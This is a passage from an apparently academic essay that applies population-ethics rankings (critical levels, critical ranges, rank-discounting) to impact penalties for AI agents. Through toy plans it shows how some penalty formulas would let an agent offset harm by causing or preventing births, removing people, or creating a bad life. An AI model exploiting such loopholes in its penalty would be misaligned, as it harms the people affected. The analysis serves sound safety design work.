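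Spears and Budolfson prove that every plausible ranking implies some version of the repugnant conclusion once the population includes people whom the choice doesn't affect. For example, suppose ten people already live at a welfare level of −10, and the choice is between adding ten people at 9 and adding 10,000 people at one millionth of a unit. The first addition raises the average to −0.5 and the second raises it to about −0.01, so average utilitarianism ranks adding the 10,000 barely positive lives higher.

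*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives the total view from weak assumptions about risk, without comparing a life with non-existence. Its assumption about individuals covers only lives that are certain to exist.

Huemer's argument also applies to the three plans. In an intermediate outcome, the three original people would each be 0.1 better off than at the baseline and four newcomers would live at 0.1. This outcome is better than the baseline for the same reason that A+ is better than A. Plan 2 has the same seven people, a higher total and a more equal distribution, so it is better still. Anyone who accepts Huemer's premises must accept that Plan 2 improves on the baseline, and a net penalty should then be zero.

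This argument is hard to fault as a ranking of outcomes, but it is incomplete as a reason to waive a penalty. The step to Plan 2 takes 4.1 units from the best-off person to benefit newcomers who, in the intermediate outcome, already exist and are badly off. In the agent's actual choice they don't exist yet, and only the person who falls from 10 to 6 has a complaint. Huemer's doubts about intuition don't help much here, since seven people are easy to picture. Four newcomers are enough to cancel the penalty for Plan 2, so the problem can arise even if, as some of the 2021 signatories argue, the repugnant conclusion may never arise in practice because it needs enormous populations.

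### The case for a positive level

The best argument for a positive level, at least for a penalty, is also about small numbers. In the family example, helping the disabled child scores 11 − 2c and having a second child scores 12 − 3c, so helping the first child scores higher when c is greater than 1. With c = 3 the scores are 5 and 3, so an agent that diverts the support to a second child receives a penalty of 2, compared with none under the plain sum. The penalty is smaller than the first child's loss of 5 because the second child's life is 3 units above the level, which offsets part of the loss.

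A positive level also changes how an agent would divide a fixed budget. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, study a planner who shares a single resource equally and chooses how many people there will be. Under the average view, the best population is one person, however large the resource. Under critical-level utilitarianism, the best population is smaller when c is higher. Suppose there are 100 units of the resource and someone who receives x units has welfare 10 − 10/x. With c = 0, the best choice is 50 people at welfare 5. With c = 3, it is 35 people at 6.5. An agent planning housing on a fixed site would face a similar choice, and people who prefer 35 good homes to 50 worse ones have a reason for a positive level that does not depend on the repugnant conclusion. Zuber and colleagues acknowledge an argument of this type, in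 which someone might find independence plausible but find it implausible that, in realistic cases, extra lives worth living never make things worse.

A positive level does avoid that conclusion as Parfit stated it. With c = 3, no number of people at welfare 1 can outweigh a thousand people at 100. But the same problem arises just above the level, where 97,001 people at 4 score higher than the thousand at 100. Sakamoto considers the reply that this is tolerable if the level is high enough, since everyone in the larger population would then have a decent life. He answers that a high critical level is a "double-edged sword" because of what it implies for lives below it.

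### The penalty and its scores

When the critical-level formula is the aggregator in a net penalty, with g left out and β = 1, three kinds of change make up the penalty:

- lowering an existing person's welfare by d adds d
- adding a person at welfare v adds c − v
- removing a person at welfare v adds v − c

A negative amount offsets harm done elsewhere. Removing someone here means taking them off the list altogether. Killing does not do this if the list covers everyone who ever lives, as Blackorby and colleagues assume.

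The penalties are 4 for Plan 1, max(0, 4c − 8) for Plan 2 and max(0, 6 − c) for Plan 3.

| c | Plan 1: harm one | Plan 2: harm one, add four at 3 | Plan 3: harm one, remove one at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 0 |

At c = 3 the newcomers do not change the penalty, which many people would want. But the agent receives a smaller penalty for harming one person and removing another than for the harm alone.

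No value of c gives Plan 1 the lowest penalty. Plan 2 has a lower penalty than Plan 1 when c is below 3, and Plan 3 does when c is above 2. The same problem arises whenever an agent could add somebody who would be better off than somebody it could remove, because every critical level gives it credit for the addition, the removal, or both. Neither a larger β nor a concave g changes the signs, so neither solves the problem.

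The two errors are not equally serious. With c = 0, an agent gains nothing by removing anyone whose life is worth living, though it can offset harm by adding people. With c = 3, only newcomers with welfare above 3 offset harm, but one person at 7 still cancels all the harm in Plan 1, and removing anyone with welfare between 0 and 3 improves the score. If an agent can kill people and the score treats the dead as absent, zero is much safer. If removal can only mean that someone is never born, the case for a positive level is stronger.

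A positive level can also penalize a plan that harms nobody. Suppose a fourth plan raises each of the three people by 1 and adds four people at 1. With c = 3, the gains add 3 and the new people subtract 8, so the penalty is 5. That is more than the penalty for Plan 1, which takes 4 units from someone and benefits no one.

### The sadistic conclusion

The main objection in the literature to a positive critical level is the sadistic conclusion, which Gustaf Arrhenius introduced in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). Suppose an agent can complete its task in only two ways. One creates a person at −5, whose life is bad for them, and the other creates nine people at 2, whose lives are worth living. With c = 3, the penalty is 8 for the bad life and 9 for the nine good ones, so the agent creates the person with the bad life.

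Raising the level makes this worse. With c = 3, it takes nine people at 2 to outweigh the person at −5. With c = 4 it takes five, and with c = 10 only two. A concave g that gives extra weight to bad lives helps a little. With g(u) = 1 − 2^(−u/4) and c = 3, the number rises from nine to sixteen. It can't become infinite, because each person at 2 adds the same amount to the penalty.

Huemer raises a version about whole populations, which he calls the strong sadistic conclusion: for any world full of tormented people, some larger world of people with lives barely worth living is worse. With c = 3, a million people at −100 score −103 million, and 52 million people at 1 score −104 million. He finds this much less plausible than the repugnant conclusion, and comparing the two directly, it is hard to disagree. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) accept in *Critical-Level Population Principles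 and the Repugnant Conclusion* that no critical-level ranking can avoid both conclusions.

*Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion* (Franz and Spears, 2020) shows that, under mild assumptions, any view on which adding people with lives worth living can make things worse implies some case of the sadistic conclusion. Suppose that adding one person with a slightly good life makes things worse. Adding a person at exactly 0 must then make things worse too, and adding enough people at 0 is worse still. By continuity, adding one person just below 0 is better than adding that many people just above it. With a critical level of c = 3, for example, adding one person at −0.1 lowers the total by 3.1, while adding two people at 0.1 lowers it by 5.8.

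Defenders of a positive level mostly accept the conclusion and argue that it is less bad than it sounds. Blackorby and colleagues point out that their view already counts every addition below c as a change for the worse. Adding one person at 2 is better than adding one at −5, but each further person at 2 makes things a little worse, and adding nine of them is worse than adding the one at −5. Franz and Spears quote Bossert's version of the reply, that for a supporter of a positive level the competing additions are "not very attractive to begin with".

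That is a consistent position about which outcomes are better, but it doesn't carry over to a penalty for harm. The person at −5 has a life that is bad for them, while the nine people at 2 do not, and their arrival makes nobody else worse off. If they crowded other people, those losses would already be in the sum. So the 9 units of penalty don't correspond to harm to anyone, yet the agent accepts a real harm to avoid them. Designers could still defend the number if they wanted to discourage population growth itself, but that is a different aim from protecting people from side effects.

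Another reply is that the problem arises only when things are already going badly. Blackorby and colleagues argue that if any available outcome has an average above the critical level, the best outcome does too, so it can't be a population made up entirely of bad lives. This answers the version of the problem about whole populations but not the version about additions, which is the one an agent would face. If the agent starts from the baseline of 10, 6 and 2 and has to add either the person at −5 or the nine people at 2, the resulting averages are 3.25 and 3. With c = 3, the agent adds the person at −5, even though the resulting average is above the critical level. A penalty also has to guide choices among second-best options, because a large task reward can lead the agent to accept one.

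Blackorby and colleagues' most practical reply is that the alternatives require too much information. A ranking that avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, and never favours adding a person with a bad life, has to give up existence independence. An agent using it would need to know about the long dead and about strangers in distant places. They suspect that decision makers could not get this data and would have to act as if independence held anyway. This reply is stronger for an AI agent than for a moral philosopher, since the agent must calculate a score. But it doesn't support choosing a positive critical level over zero. Total utilitarianism, which sets the level at zero, also satisfies existence independence and avoids the sadistic conclusion, but under it, four newcomers cancel the penalty in Plan 2.

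## A range of levels instead of one

With a single critical level, almost every new life counts as either a gain or a loss, so an agent can offset harm by causing births that count as gains or preventing births that count as losses. Most people don't think about births this way. In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) describes the intuition of neutrality, which holds that it is good to make existing people's lives go better, but that adding a person to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. He quotes Jan Narveson's 1973 statement that "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

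The intuition shapes public decisions. Safer roads save lives, and many of the survivors go on to have children. All their descendants together usually have far more welfare than the survivors, yet economists routinely leave them out when valuing road safety. Broome argues that a shortage of resources can't explain this. If newcomers used up more than their own lives were worth, the same would be true on average of people already alive, and societies work hard to keep those people alive.

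The intuition has limits. Adding a person whose life is full of suffering makes the world worse, and adding someone with an extremely good life may make it better. Broome calls the levels of welfare between these extremes the neutral range.

Strong Pareto allows at most one level at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before, so "neutral" can't mean "equally good" across a range of levels. Broome therefore considers a weaker reading, on which neither of two options is better than the other, but they aren't equally good either. His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying in France with his mother and joining the Free French Forces in Britain. On this reading, if someone is added in the neutral range, the new world is non-comparable with the old one. No contradiction follows, because two worlds can both be non-comparable with a third while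 one of them is better than the other.

### Critical bands and critical ranges

Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *The structure of critical sets*, trace the formal version of this idea to an exchange in 1992. Broome objected to critical-level utilitarianism, arguing that any single level is hard to identify and justify. Blackorby and Donaldson replied by replacing the level with an interval. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, then characterised the resulting rankings, which compare populations of the same size as generalised utilitarianism does but leave some pairs of different-sized populations unranked.

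Let Q be an interval of welfare levels with a lower end L and an upper end U. If two populations u and v have the same size, the one with the higher total is better. If their sizes differ, there are two definitions:

- Critical-band utilitarianism: u is at least as good as v if Σ(uᵢ − c) ≥ Σ(vᵢ − c) for every c in Q.
- Critical-range utilitarianism: u is better than v if Σ(uᵢ − c) > Σ(vᵢ − c) for every c in Q.

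When neither population passes the test, they are non-comparable. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, compares one person with welfare 5 to three people with welfare 2. With a critical level of 0, the three people score higher, 6 to 5. With a critical level of 4, the one person scores higher, 1 to −6. If the interval contains both 0 and 4, neither population is better.

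Many writers have treated the two definitions as the same theory. Bossert and his co-authors prove that they coincide only when Q is open, meaning that it leaves out both of its ends. Otherwise, they can give different results for Plan 2. Suppose Q runs from 2 to 4. At c = 2 the baseline scores 18 − 6 = 12 and Plan 2 scores 26 − 14 = 12, and at every higher level the baseline scores more. Under the critical-band definition, a tie at one end doesn't matter, so the baseline is better. Under the critical-range definition, the baseline and Plan 2 are non-comparable if Q includes 2, and the baseline is better if Q leaves it out.

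A critical band gives the same ranking whether or not Q includes either end. For a critical range, including an end reduces the number of possible comparisons. Bossert and colleagues favour the open interval. They suggest that if adding a person at some level is neutral, adding someone very slightly better or worse off should be neutral too. This condition fails at an end that belongs to the range.

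Designers who want a numerical penalty can mostly ignore this distinction, since the fall in value at c = 2 is zero under either definition. But a hard constraint that forbade every outcome worse than the baseline would forbid Plan 2 under a critical band from 2 to 4 and allow it under a critical range that includes 2.

The range also needs an interpretation. Broome objected that non-comparability usually comes from a clash between different values, such as patriotism and love for one's mother, whereas adding a person involves no clash. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, answers that one outcome is better than another when people are required to prefer it. Some people may reasonably welcome a newcomer at any welfare above 2, and others only above 4. If both preferences are permissible, then adding a person whose welfare is between 2 and 4 is neither better nor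 worse than not adding them. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and The Intuition of Neutrality*, also defends the neutral range against Broome, using both this account and one based on "rough equality". Broome himself came to prefer a single critical level whose position is vague. That is a different theory of value, but designers still have the same interval of candidate levels.

A range affects only comparisons between populations of different sizes, so the penalty for Plan 1 is 4 however wide the range is. Thornley considers this a weakness because he thinks populations of the same size can also be non-comparable. His example is a turbulent life of great highs and lows compared with a drab one of "Muzak and potatoes".

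### Turning a range into a penalty

An agent can't subtract "non-comparable" from its reward. What designers can do is work out the net penalty at each level in the range. Let H be the fall in total welfare among people who exist in both the baseline and the outcome. With β = 1, the penalty at level c, before any floor at zero, is

D(c) = H + Σ (c − v) over people added + Σ (v − c) over people removed

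where v is each person's welfare and, as before, removing people means taking them off the list altogether. For the range from 2 to 4, this gives 4 for Plan 1 at every level, 0 to 8 for Plan 2, and 4 down to 2 for Plan 3.

There are two simple ways to get a single penalty from the range. A permissive rule uses the smallest value of D(c) in the range, or zero if that value is negative, so it penalizes only outcomes that are worse at every level. A cautious rule uses the largest value, or zero if that is negative. On Rabinowicz's interpretation, the permissive rule penalizes an outcome only if every reasonable person would rank it below the baseline, and the cautious rule penalizes it if even one would.

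If the agent adds k people and removes r, the level c affects D(c) only through the term (k − r) × c. D(c) is therefore linear in c, so calculating it at the two ends of the range gives its smallest and largest values.

| Rule | Range | Plan 1: harm one | Plan 2: harm one, add four at 3 | Plan 3: harm one, remove one at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 2 to 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 2 to 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
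| Permissive | 1 to 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cautious | 1 to 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

Neither rule can reverse a ranking that holds across the whole range. If one plan is better than another at every level, its D(c) is lower at every level, so its smallest and largest values are lower too. The rules can disagree only about plans whose ranking depends on the level.

### Greedy neutrality

The permissive rule is much worse than the other rule, although it looks like the natural way to apply the intuition of neutrality because it gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. When the population grows, the penalty is smallest at L, so the agent gets a credit of v − L for each person added at v. When the population shrinks, the penalty is smallest at U, so the agent gets a credit of U − v for each person removed. Both credits are positive for anyone strictly inside the range, whereas a single level never gives credit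 for both adding and removing the same person.

With the range from 2 to 4, four newcomers at welfare level 3 reduce the penalty for Plan 1's harm to zero, even though the agent has taken 4 units of welfare from someone. With five newcomers, the penalty is still zero, the agent has one unit of credit left over, and the outcome is non-comparable with the baseline under every version of the theory.

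Broome saw this problem in the ranking itself and called it greedy neutrality. Rabinowicz illustrates it with an example of three people and a range that contains both 1 and 3.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | doesn't exist |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B is A with Cain added inside the neutral range, so A is not better than B. C is better than B, because Cain gains 2, Eve loses only 1, and everyone ends up equal. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, so A is not better than C. Yet moving from A to C harms Eve and adds Cain at 3, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral addition therefore cancels the harm, though one would expect a bad change and a neutral one to be bad overall. In other examples, adding a life within the range cancels a benefit, and preventing such a life can also cancel a harm or a benefit.

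The effect has no upper limit. In another of Rabinowicz's examples, Adam has 30 and Eve has 40. Both fall to 3, and a hundred other people come into existence at 3. If the range runs from 1 to 3, the two outcomes are non-comparable. Under the permissive rule, 32 newcomers would be enough to reduce the penalty to zero, because each one offsets 2 of the 64 units that Adam and Eve lose.

Thornley extends the objection to lives with nothing good or bad in them. If the range includes the welfare of such empty lives, then adding enough of them to any wonderful population makes the result not better than any given terrible population. Suppose the range runs from −1 to 4, and the baseline contains one person at 20 and ten people at 0. An agent makes the one person's life terrible, at −20, and prevents the other ten from ever existing. At c = 4 the baseline and the outcome both score −24, so the permissive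 penalty is zero.

Broome's main worry was practical. He expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people and also to raise or lower the number of people who will ever live. A change in numbers repeats in each later generation, so it is likely to be large. If a wide range of lives is neutral, this change will probably cancel out the badness of the deaths, making global warming neither good nor bad. The same would hold for a change in taxes. Broome called this absurd and gave up the intuition, at least as a claim about which outcomes are better. Similarly, under the permissive rule, the more births an agent caused or prevented, the more harm would go unpenalized.

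Rabinowicz answers that the objection confuses two meanings of "neutral". In the stronger sense, a neutral change leaves the value of the world exactly the same, so adding it to a harm should still give a harm. In the weaker sense, a neutral change makes the world neither better nor worse on its own, but it may still interact with other changes. Non-comparable additions are neutral only in the weaker sense, so on his view their greediness is no defect. He adds that Broome's vague single level is just as greedy. In the example of Adam and Eve, a level of 1 favours the larger population by 204 to 68, and a level of 3 favours the smaller one by 64 to 0. If the true level lies between 1 and 3 and has no exact value, it is indeterminate which outcome is better.

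This successfully defends the ranking by showing that the definition is consistent and that Broome's alternative has a similar drawback, but it doesn't justify the permissive rule. Designers who want to leave births out of a penalty need a stronger kind of neutrality, in which adding people doesn't affect how other harms count, and Rabinowicz agrees that a range can't provide that.

Broome considered two other solutions. One was to discount future welfare, which would shrink the effect of later generations. He rejected it because, applied consistently, it makes the killing of thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars far worse than the killing of millions in the Second World War. The other was to treat the intuition as a claim about responsibility. A couple who decide against having a child may pass up a chance to make the world better and still do nothing wrong. This idea is more promising for a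 side-effect penalty, because the penalty is meant to hold an agent responsible for harm and need not measure the value of the whole outcome. But it moves away from ranges of levels and towards leaving newcomers out of the sum.

### The cautious rule

Under the cautious rule, the penalty is largest at U when the population grows, so adding a person at v raises it by U − v. When the population shrinks, the penalty is largest at L, so removing a person at v raises it by v − L. Both amounts are positive for anyone strictly inside the range. For the same person, they add up to U − L, the width of the range. With a single level the width is zero, so adding a person and removing the same person change the penalty by equal and opposite amounts.

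This is how the rule solves the problem that no single critical level could solve. Plan 1 has the lowest penalty only if the rule evaluates additions at a level above 3 and removals at a level below 2, and a range from 1 to 4 does both. With that range, the cautious penalties for Plans 1, 2 and 3 are 4, 8 and 5. A range from 2 to 4 narrowly fails, because the person whom the agent removes in Plan 3 is exactly at the lower end and so adds nothing to the penalty.

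The agent still earns credit for adding people above the range or removing people below it. With U = 4, adding someone at 8 cancels all of Plan 1's harm, and with L = 1, the agent gains a unit by removing someone at 0. Designers can limit the credit for removals without much drawback by setting L at zero or lower. At zero, only removing someone with a bad life earns credit. Credit for additions is harder to limit, because a high U has other drawbacks.

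The main drawback is that welcome births count as impact. Suppose an agent at a hospital helps a couple have a child whom they want and who will live at 3. With U = 4, the child adds 1 to the penalty, and only the parents' own gains can offset it. Five such children add 5, which is more than Plan 1's penalty of 4, so an agent with only these two options would take 4 units from someone rather than let the children be born. Raising U to 7 would stop newcomers at 7 or below from offsetting harm, but a single child at 3 would then add 4, as much as Plan 1. The earlier plan that makes all three people better off by 1 and adds four people at 1 has a cautious penalty of 9 with U = 4, more than twice the penalty for Plan 1.

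Births that would have happened anyway incur no penalty, since they are part of the inaction baseline. If the agent prevents one of them, it incurs a penalty of v − L. The cautious rule therefore discourages any change in population size, in either direction. That may be desirable in a penalty meant to limit an agent's impact, but it would be a serious handicap for a system that schedules fertility treatment or plans housing.

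The rule also brings back the sadistic conclusion. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4 and the agent can either add one person at −1 or add six people at 3. The ranking leaves these options non-comparable, since adding the six is better at c = 0 (a gain of 18 against a loss of 1) but worse at c = 4 (a loss of 6 against a loss of 5). The cautious penalty is 5 for adding the one person and 6 for adding the six, so the agent creates the bad life. When the population grows, the cautious rule is identical to critical-level utilitarianism at U, so the objections to a high critical level apply to it in those cases.

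The range affects the penalty only through the net change in the number of people. If an agent adds as many people as it removes, c drops out of D(c), so replacing one person at 3 with another at 3 incurs no penalty under either rule. Designers could instead use U as the critical level for every addition and L for every removal. Replacing someone with another person at the same welfare level would then incur a penalty of U − L. This penalty no longer corresponds to any single level in the range, but it may be closer to what a cautious designer wants.

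### A margin that does not grow with numbers

Greediness and the cost of births both grow with each additional person, because the width of the range applies to everyone who joins or leaves. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, propose a family of rankings in which this need not happen. They keep one critical level α and require the better population to win by a margin. A population u is at least as good as v if

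Σ(uᵢ − α) − Σ(vᵢ − α) ≥ h(k)

where k is the difference in size and h(0) = 0, so populations of the same size need no margin. If h(k) = β × k for some constant β, the result is the critical band from α − β to α + β. The band from 2 to 4, for example, is a level of 3 with a margin of 1 per person. (This β has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) But the margin can also be a constant δ whatever the difference in size. The range for adding k people at the same welfare is then α − δ/k to α + δ/k, which narrows as the numbers rise. With α = 3 and δ = 1, it runs from 2 to 4 for one newcomer, from 2.75 to 3.25 for four, and from 2.99 to 3.01 for a hundred.

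The permissive penalty subtracts the margin from the penalty at α, and the cautious penalty adds it. With a constant margin of 1, Plan 2 scores between 3 and 5, compared with 0 to 8 under the band. Newcomers at exactly 3 can now hide at most one unit of harm, however many of them there are, which greatly weakens Broome's objection.

However, the flat margin also gives weaker protection against removals, because the cautious rule adds it only once. Suppose an agent harms one person by 4 and also removes three people at 2. Each removal lowers the penalty by 1, and the margin raises it by 1 in total, so the penalty is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, less than for the harm alone. With the band from 1 to 4, each removal would have raised the penalty by 1. As the number of people affected grows, a constant margin behaves more and more like a single level and has the same faults.

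Bossert, Cato and Kamaga also work out which members of the family avoid the classic objections. A ranking avoids the repugnant conclusion if α is positive or if the margin h(k) is larger than −α × k for every k. It avoids the sadistic conclusion only if h(k) is at least |α| × k for every k. The band from 2 to 4 fails this second test, because at every level in the band, adding one person at −1 is better than adding four people at 1. A band with a positive midpoint passes both tests if it reaches down to zero. So does a level of zero with any constant positive margin.

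These advantages of a ranking don't carry over to a penalty, because a penalty can't leave hard cases undecided. With a range from 0 to 4, the cautious rule led the agent to create the bad life. The permissive rule uses a critical level of 0 for added people, so enough newcomers with lives barely worth living can offset any harm, as they can under the plain sum.

### Ranges under risk

An agent rarely knows who will be born. In the University of Texas at Austin working paper *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) ask what an incomplete ranking must look like when outcomes are uncertain. They start from a set of value functions that may disagree. One lottery over outcomes is at least as good as another if its expected value is at least as high under every function in the set.

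They add a principle called Personal Good. Suppose each possible person is as likely to exist in one lottery as in another. If each person's prospects, given that they exist, are also the same in both, the lotteries are equally good. If some people's prospects are better in one lottery and everyone else's are the same in both, that lottery is better.

Much of the argument depends on a comparison of two lotteries. In the first, a fair coin decides whether three people, i, j and k, all exist at the same welfare or only i exists. In the second, i exists for certain and the coin decides which of j and k also exists. In both lotteries i is certain to exist and j and k each have an even chance, so the lotteries must be equally good. Every value function in the set must therefore place two such lives halfway between one and three. This rules out any view on which additional lives at the same welfare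 matter less as the population grows. Average utilitarianism passes this test, since the average is the same in every case, but it fails a version in which i has welfare 6 and j and k have 0. The expected average is then 4 in the first lottery and 3 in the second, although the lotteries are still equally good according to Personal Good.

Under a few standard assumptions, including that the ranking can compare any two outcomes with the same people, each function in the set is a critical-level formula. The functions share one transformation of welfare and can differ only in their critical levels. If these levels form a bounded interval, the ranking is an expected-value version of critical-band utilitarianism.

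The result matters for computing a penalty because the order of the steps can change the answer. Take a range from 2 to 4 and a baseline of two people at 3. An agent's plan will leave either three people at 3 or one person at 3, with equal chances. Under the cautious rule each outcome has a penalty of 1, so the average penalty is 1. If the designers average D(c) over the two outcomes first and then take the worst level, the average is zero at every level and so is the penalty. The Texas axioms support averaging first, since they imply that the gamble and the baseline are equally good.

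However, averaging first lets an agent change the size of the population at random without penalty, as long as the expected number of people stays the same. For example, adding a person at level 3 incurs a penalty of 1, and so does removing one, but tossing a coin to choose between the two incurs no penalty.

Lederman and his co-authors see a closely related oddity as a reason to give up ranges altogether. Their last axiom, Negative Dominance, states that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other. Suppose the coin toss is improved slightly, so that it gives either one person at 3 or three people at 3, 3.1 and 3.1. By Personal Good, this is better than having two people at 3 for certain, and its expected value is higher by 0.1 at every level from 2 to 4. But neither of its outcomes is comparable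 with two people at 3, so under Negative Dominance it can't be better. The same construction works for any range with more than one level, so adding the axiom to the others leaves a single critical level.

The axiom is persuasive because it is hard to see how a gamble could be better if none of its possible outcomes is an improvement. Lederman and colleagues acknowledge that a defender of ranges can reject the axiom, reject Personal Good, or refuse to draw conclusions about outcomes from the ranking of lotteries. The third option would leave the range intact as a ranking of outcomes, but an agent's designers would still have to score its gambles and choose between penalizing the fair coin toss and letting the agent use it.

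## Levels that depend on who else exists

A critical level or critical range stays the same however many people there are and however well they live. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, starts instead from the view, which he thinks many people share, that an extra person adds more value to a small population than to a large one. Several families of rankings build in this idea or a related one, and all of them give up existence independence, the axiom that lets an agent ignore anyone its choice doesn't affect.

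### Dampening by numbers

The average view already ties the critical level to other people, but it gives odd results in small populations. Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, imagine a world whose only inhabitant is slightly better off than a happy present-day professor. Under the average view, adding the professor makes this world worse. Hurka proposed a compromise that behaves like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng put a version of it into a formula, number-dampened utilitarianism:

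W = f(n) × m

Here n is the number of people, m is their mean welfare and f is a positive function that never falls as n grows. If f(n) = n, this is the total view, and if f is constant, it is the average view. The formula avoids the repugnant conclusion exactly when f has a ceiling. Solving for the newcomer who leaves W unchanged gives the critical level:

c = m × [(n + 1) × f(n) / f(n + 1) − n]

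The critical level is therefore a multiple of the mean, and the multiple can change with population size. Blackorby and colleagues give an example in which f is 1 for one person, 2 for two, 2.6 for three and 3 for four or more. The critical level is then zero for one person, 0.31 of the mean for two, 0.47 of the mean for three, and equal to the mean for four or more. As under the average view, the critical level is usually negative when the mean is negative.

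With this f, the baseline of 10, 6 and 2 scores 2.6 × 6 = 15.6. Plan 1 scores 12.13, Plan 2 scores 11.14 and Plan 3 scores 12, so the penalties are 3.47, 4.46 and 3.6. Plan 1 has the lowest penalty, a result that no single critical level can give. In Plan 3 the two survivors have a critical level of 1.85, so losing the person at 2 lowers the score. In Plan 2 the level starts at 2.18, so the first newcomer at 3 raises the score. Once there are four people, the level jumps to their mean of 4.25, and the other three newcomers lower the score.

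This success depends on where f bends. If the agent harms the first person and adds one newcomer instead of four, the penalty is only 2.85, less than for the harm alone. Nobody has a good reason for putting the bend at three people rather than three billion. Blackorby and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach. They find it hard to see how anyone could define "small" and "large" without referring to how many people the solar system can support, which would mix up what is valuable with what is possible.

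The same objection applies to the simpler class of principles that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002) introduced in *Population Principles with Number‐Dependent Critical Levels*, where the critical level depends on the number of people but not on their welfare. An agent needs to know only how many strangers there are, which is much easier to find out than their welfare, but that number can still determine which option is better. Suppose the level is 0 for populations of up to three and 9 for larger ones. In the example of the family choosing between helping a disabled child and having a second child, having the second child is better by 1 if Euclid is the only other person who ever lives. If Euclid had a twin, helping the first child is better by 8.

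### Restricted critical levels

Critical-level utilitarianism with a positive level implies the sadistic conclusion. Blackorby and colleagues modified it to avoid this, using a different formula for each of three ranges of mean welfare. For a positive parameter α, the value of a population is

- n × (m − α) if m is above α
- m/α − 1 if m is above 0 but no higher than α
- n × m − 1 if m is 0 or below

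The critical level is α in the top range, the mean in the middle range and zero in the bottom range. Every population with a positive mean ranks above every population with a negative mean, so a population of good lives is never worse than a population of bad lives.

However, this restriction doesn't help the agent that must add either one person at −5 or nine people at 2 to the baseline. With α = 3, neither outcome has a mean below 3, so both keep their values under the ordinary formula. The agent still creates the bad life, because the restriction applies to whole populations and the agent is choosing between additions.

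The restricted formula also makes the critical level depend on the welfare of people the agent can't help. All three plans leave mean welfare above 3, so with α = 3 the penalties are 4, 4 and 3, as under an ordinary critical level of 3. If the population also includes two people at −20 whom the agent can't help, every mean is negative and the critical level falls to zero. Plan 2's penalty then drops from 4 to 0, and Plan 3's rises from 3 to 6.

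Blackorby and his co-authors devised this family but don't prefer it, since they value existence independence more than avoiding the sadistic conclusion. They note that the restricted and ordinary versions rank outcomes the same way whenever every available outcome has a mean above α.

### Discounting by rank

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, trace both the repugnant conclusion and the strong sadistic conclusion to the same source, which is that adding people at a given welfare level can have unlimited importance. Their formula puts a limit on this importance. It lines people up from the worst off to the best off and gives each person less weight than the one before:

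W = Σ ρʳ × [g(u₍ᵣ₎) − g(c)]

Here u₍ᵣ₎ is the welfare of the person in position r, counting from the worst off, g transforms welfare as in the generalised critical-level formula, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If the first weight is rescaled to 1, the weights always sum to less than 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.95, c = 0 and g left out, a population at welfare 1 has a value below 20 however large it is, while three people at welfare 10 have a value of 28.5.

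Asheim and Zuber's later working paper, *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, presents the formula as a middle way between two tyrannies. In one, the interests of a single worst-off person decide everything, and in the other, those of an unlimited number of better-off people do. As ρ approaches 1, the formula approaches critical-level utilitarianism, and as ρ approaches 0, it gives absolute priority to the worst off. It also favours smaller populations. Under the plain sum, the planner with 100 units of a resource to share chose 50 people at welfare 5, but with ρ = 0.95 the best choice is 30 people at welfare 7.

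The number c is the critical level only if nobody has welfare above c. Otherwise a newcomer at c pushes better-off people into positions with lower weights, so the critical level is between c and the welfare of the best-off person. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga therefore call c a "reference level" in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2022). For the baseline of 10, 6 and 2, with ρ = 1/2 and c = 3, the critical level is 6.5, more than twice c.

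With those values the penalties are 1 for Plan 1, 3.11 for Plan 2 and zero for Plan 3, which scores higher than the baseline. No other values of c and ρ give Plan 1 the lowest penalty. For c below 6, that would require both ρ² < 3/(6 − c), to beat Plan 2, and ρ² > 4/(6 − c), to beat Plan 3, which is impossible. If c is 6 or more, Plan 3 always beats Plan 1. Adding a transformation g doesn't help either, because the newcomers at 3 always stay above the removed person at 2.

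Rank-discounting also still implies a mild form of the sadistic conclusion. With ρ = 1/2 and c = 0, adding one person at −1 to the baseline lowers welfare by 4.75, while adding two people at 0.1 lowers it by 5.48, because each newcomer at the bottom halves everyone else's weight. Asheim and Zuber show that if g has a ceiling, adding enough sufficiently bad lives is worse than adding any number of good ones. This limits the problem but doesn't help an agent choosing between a few births.

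Existence independence holds here only in part. Adding the same person to two populations of the same size preserves their ranking if that person is the best off in both. If the person is the worst off in both, the ranking is preserved even when the populations differ in size. Adding someone in the middle can change the ranking.

### What strangers do to a penalty

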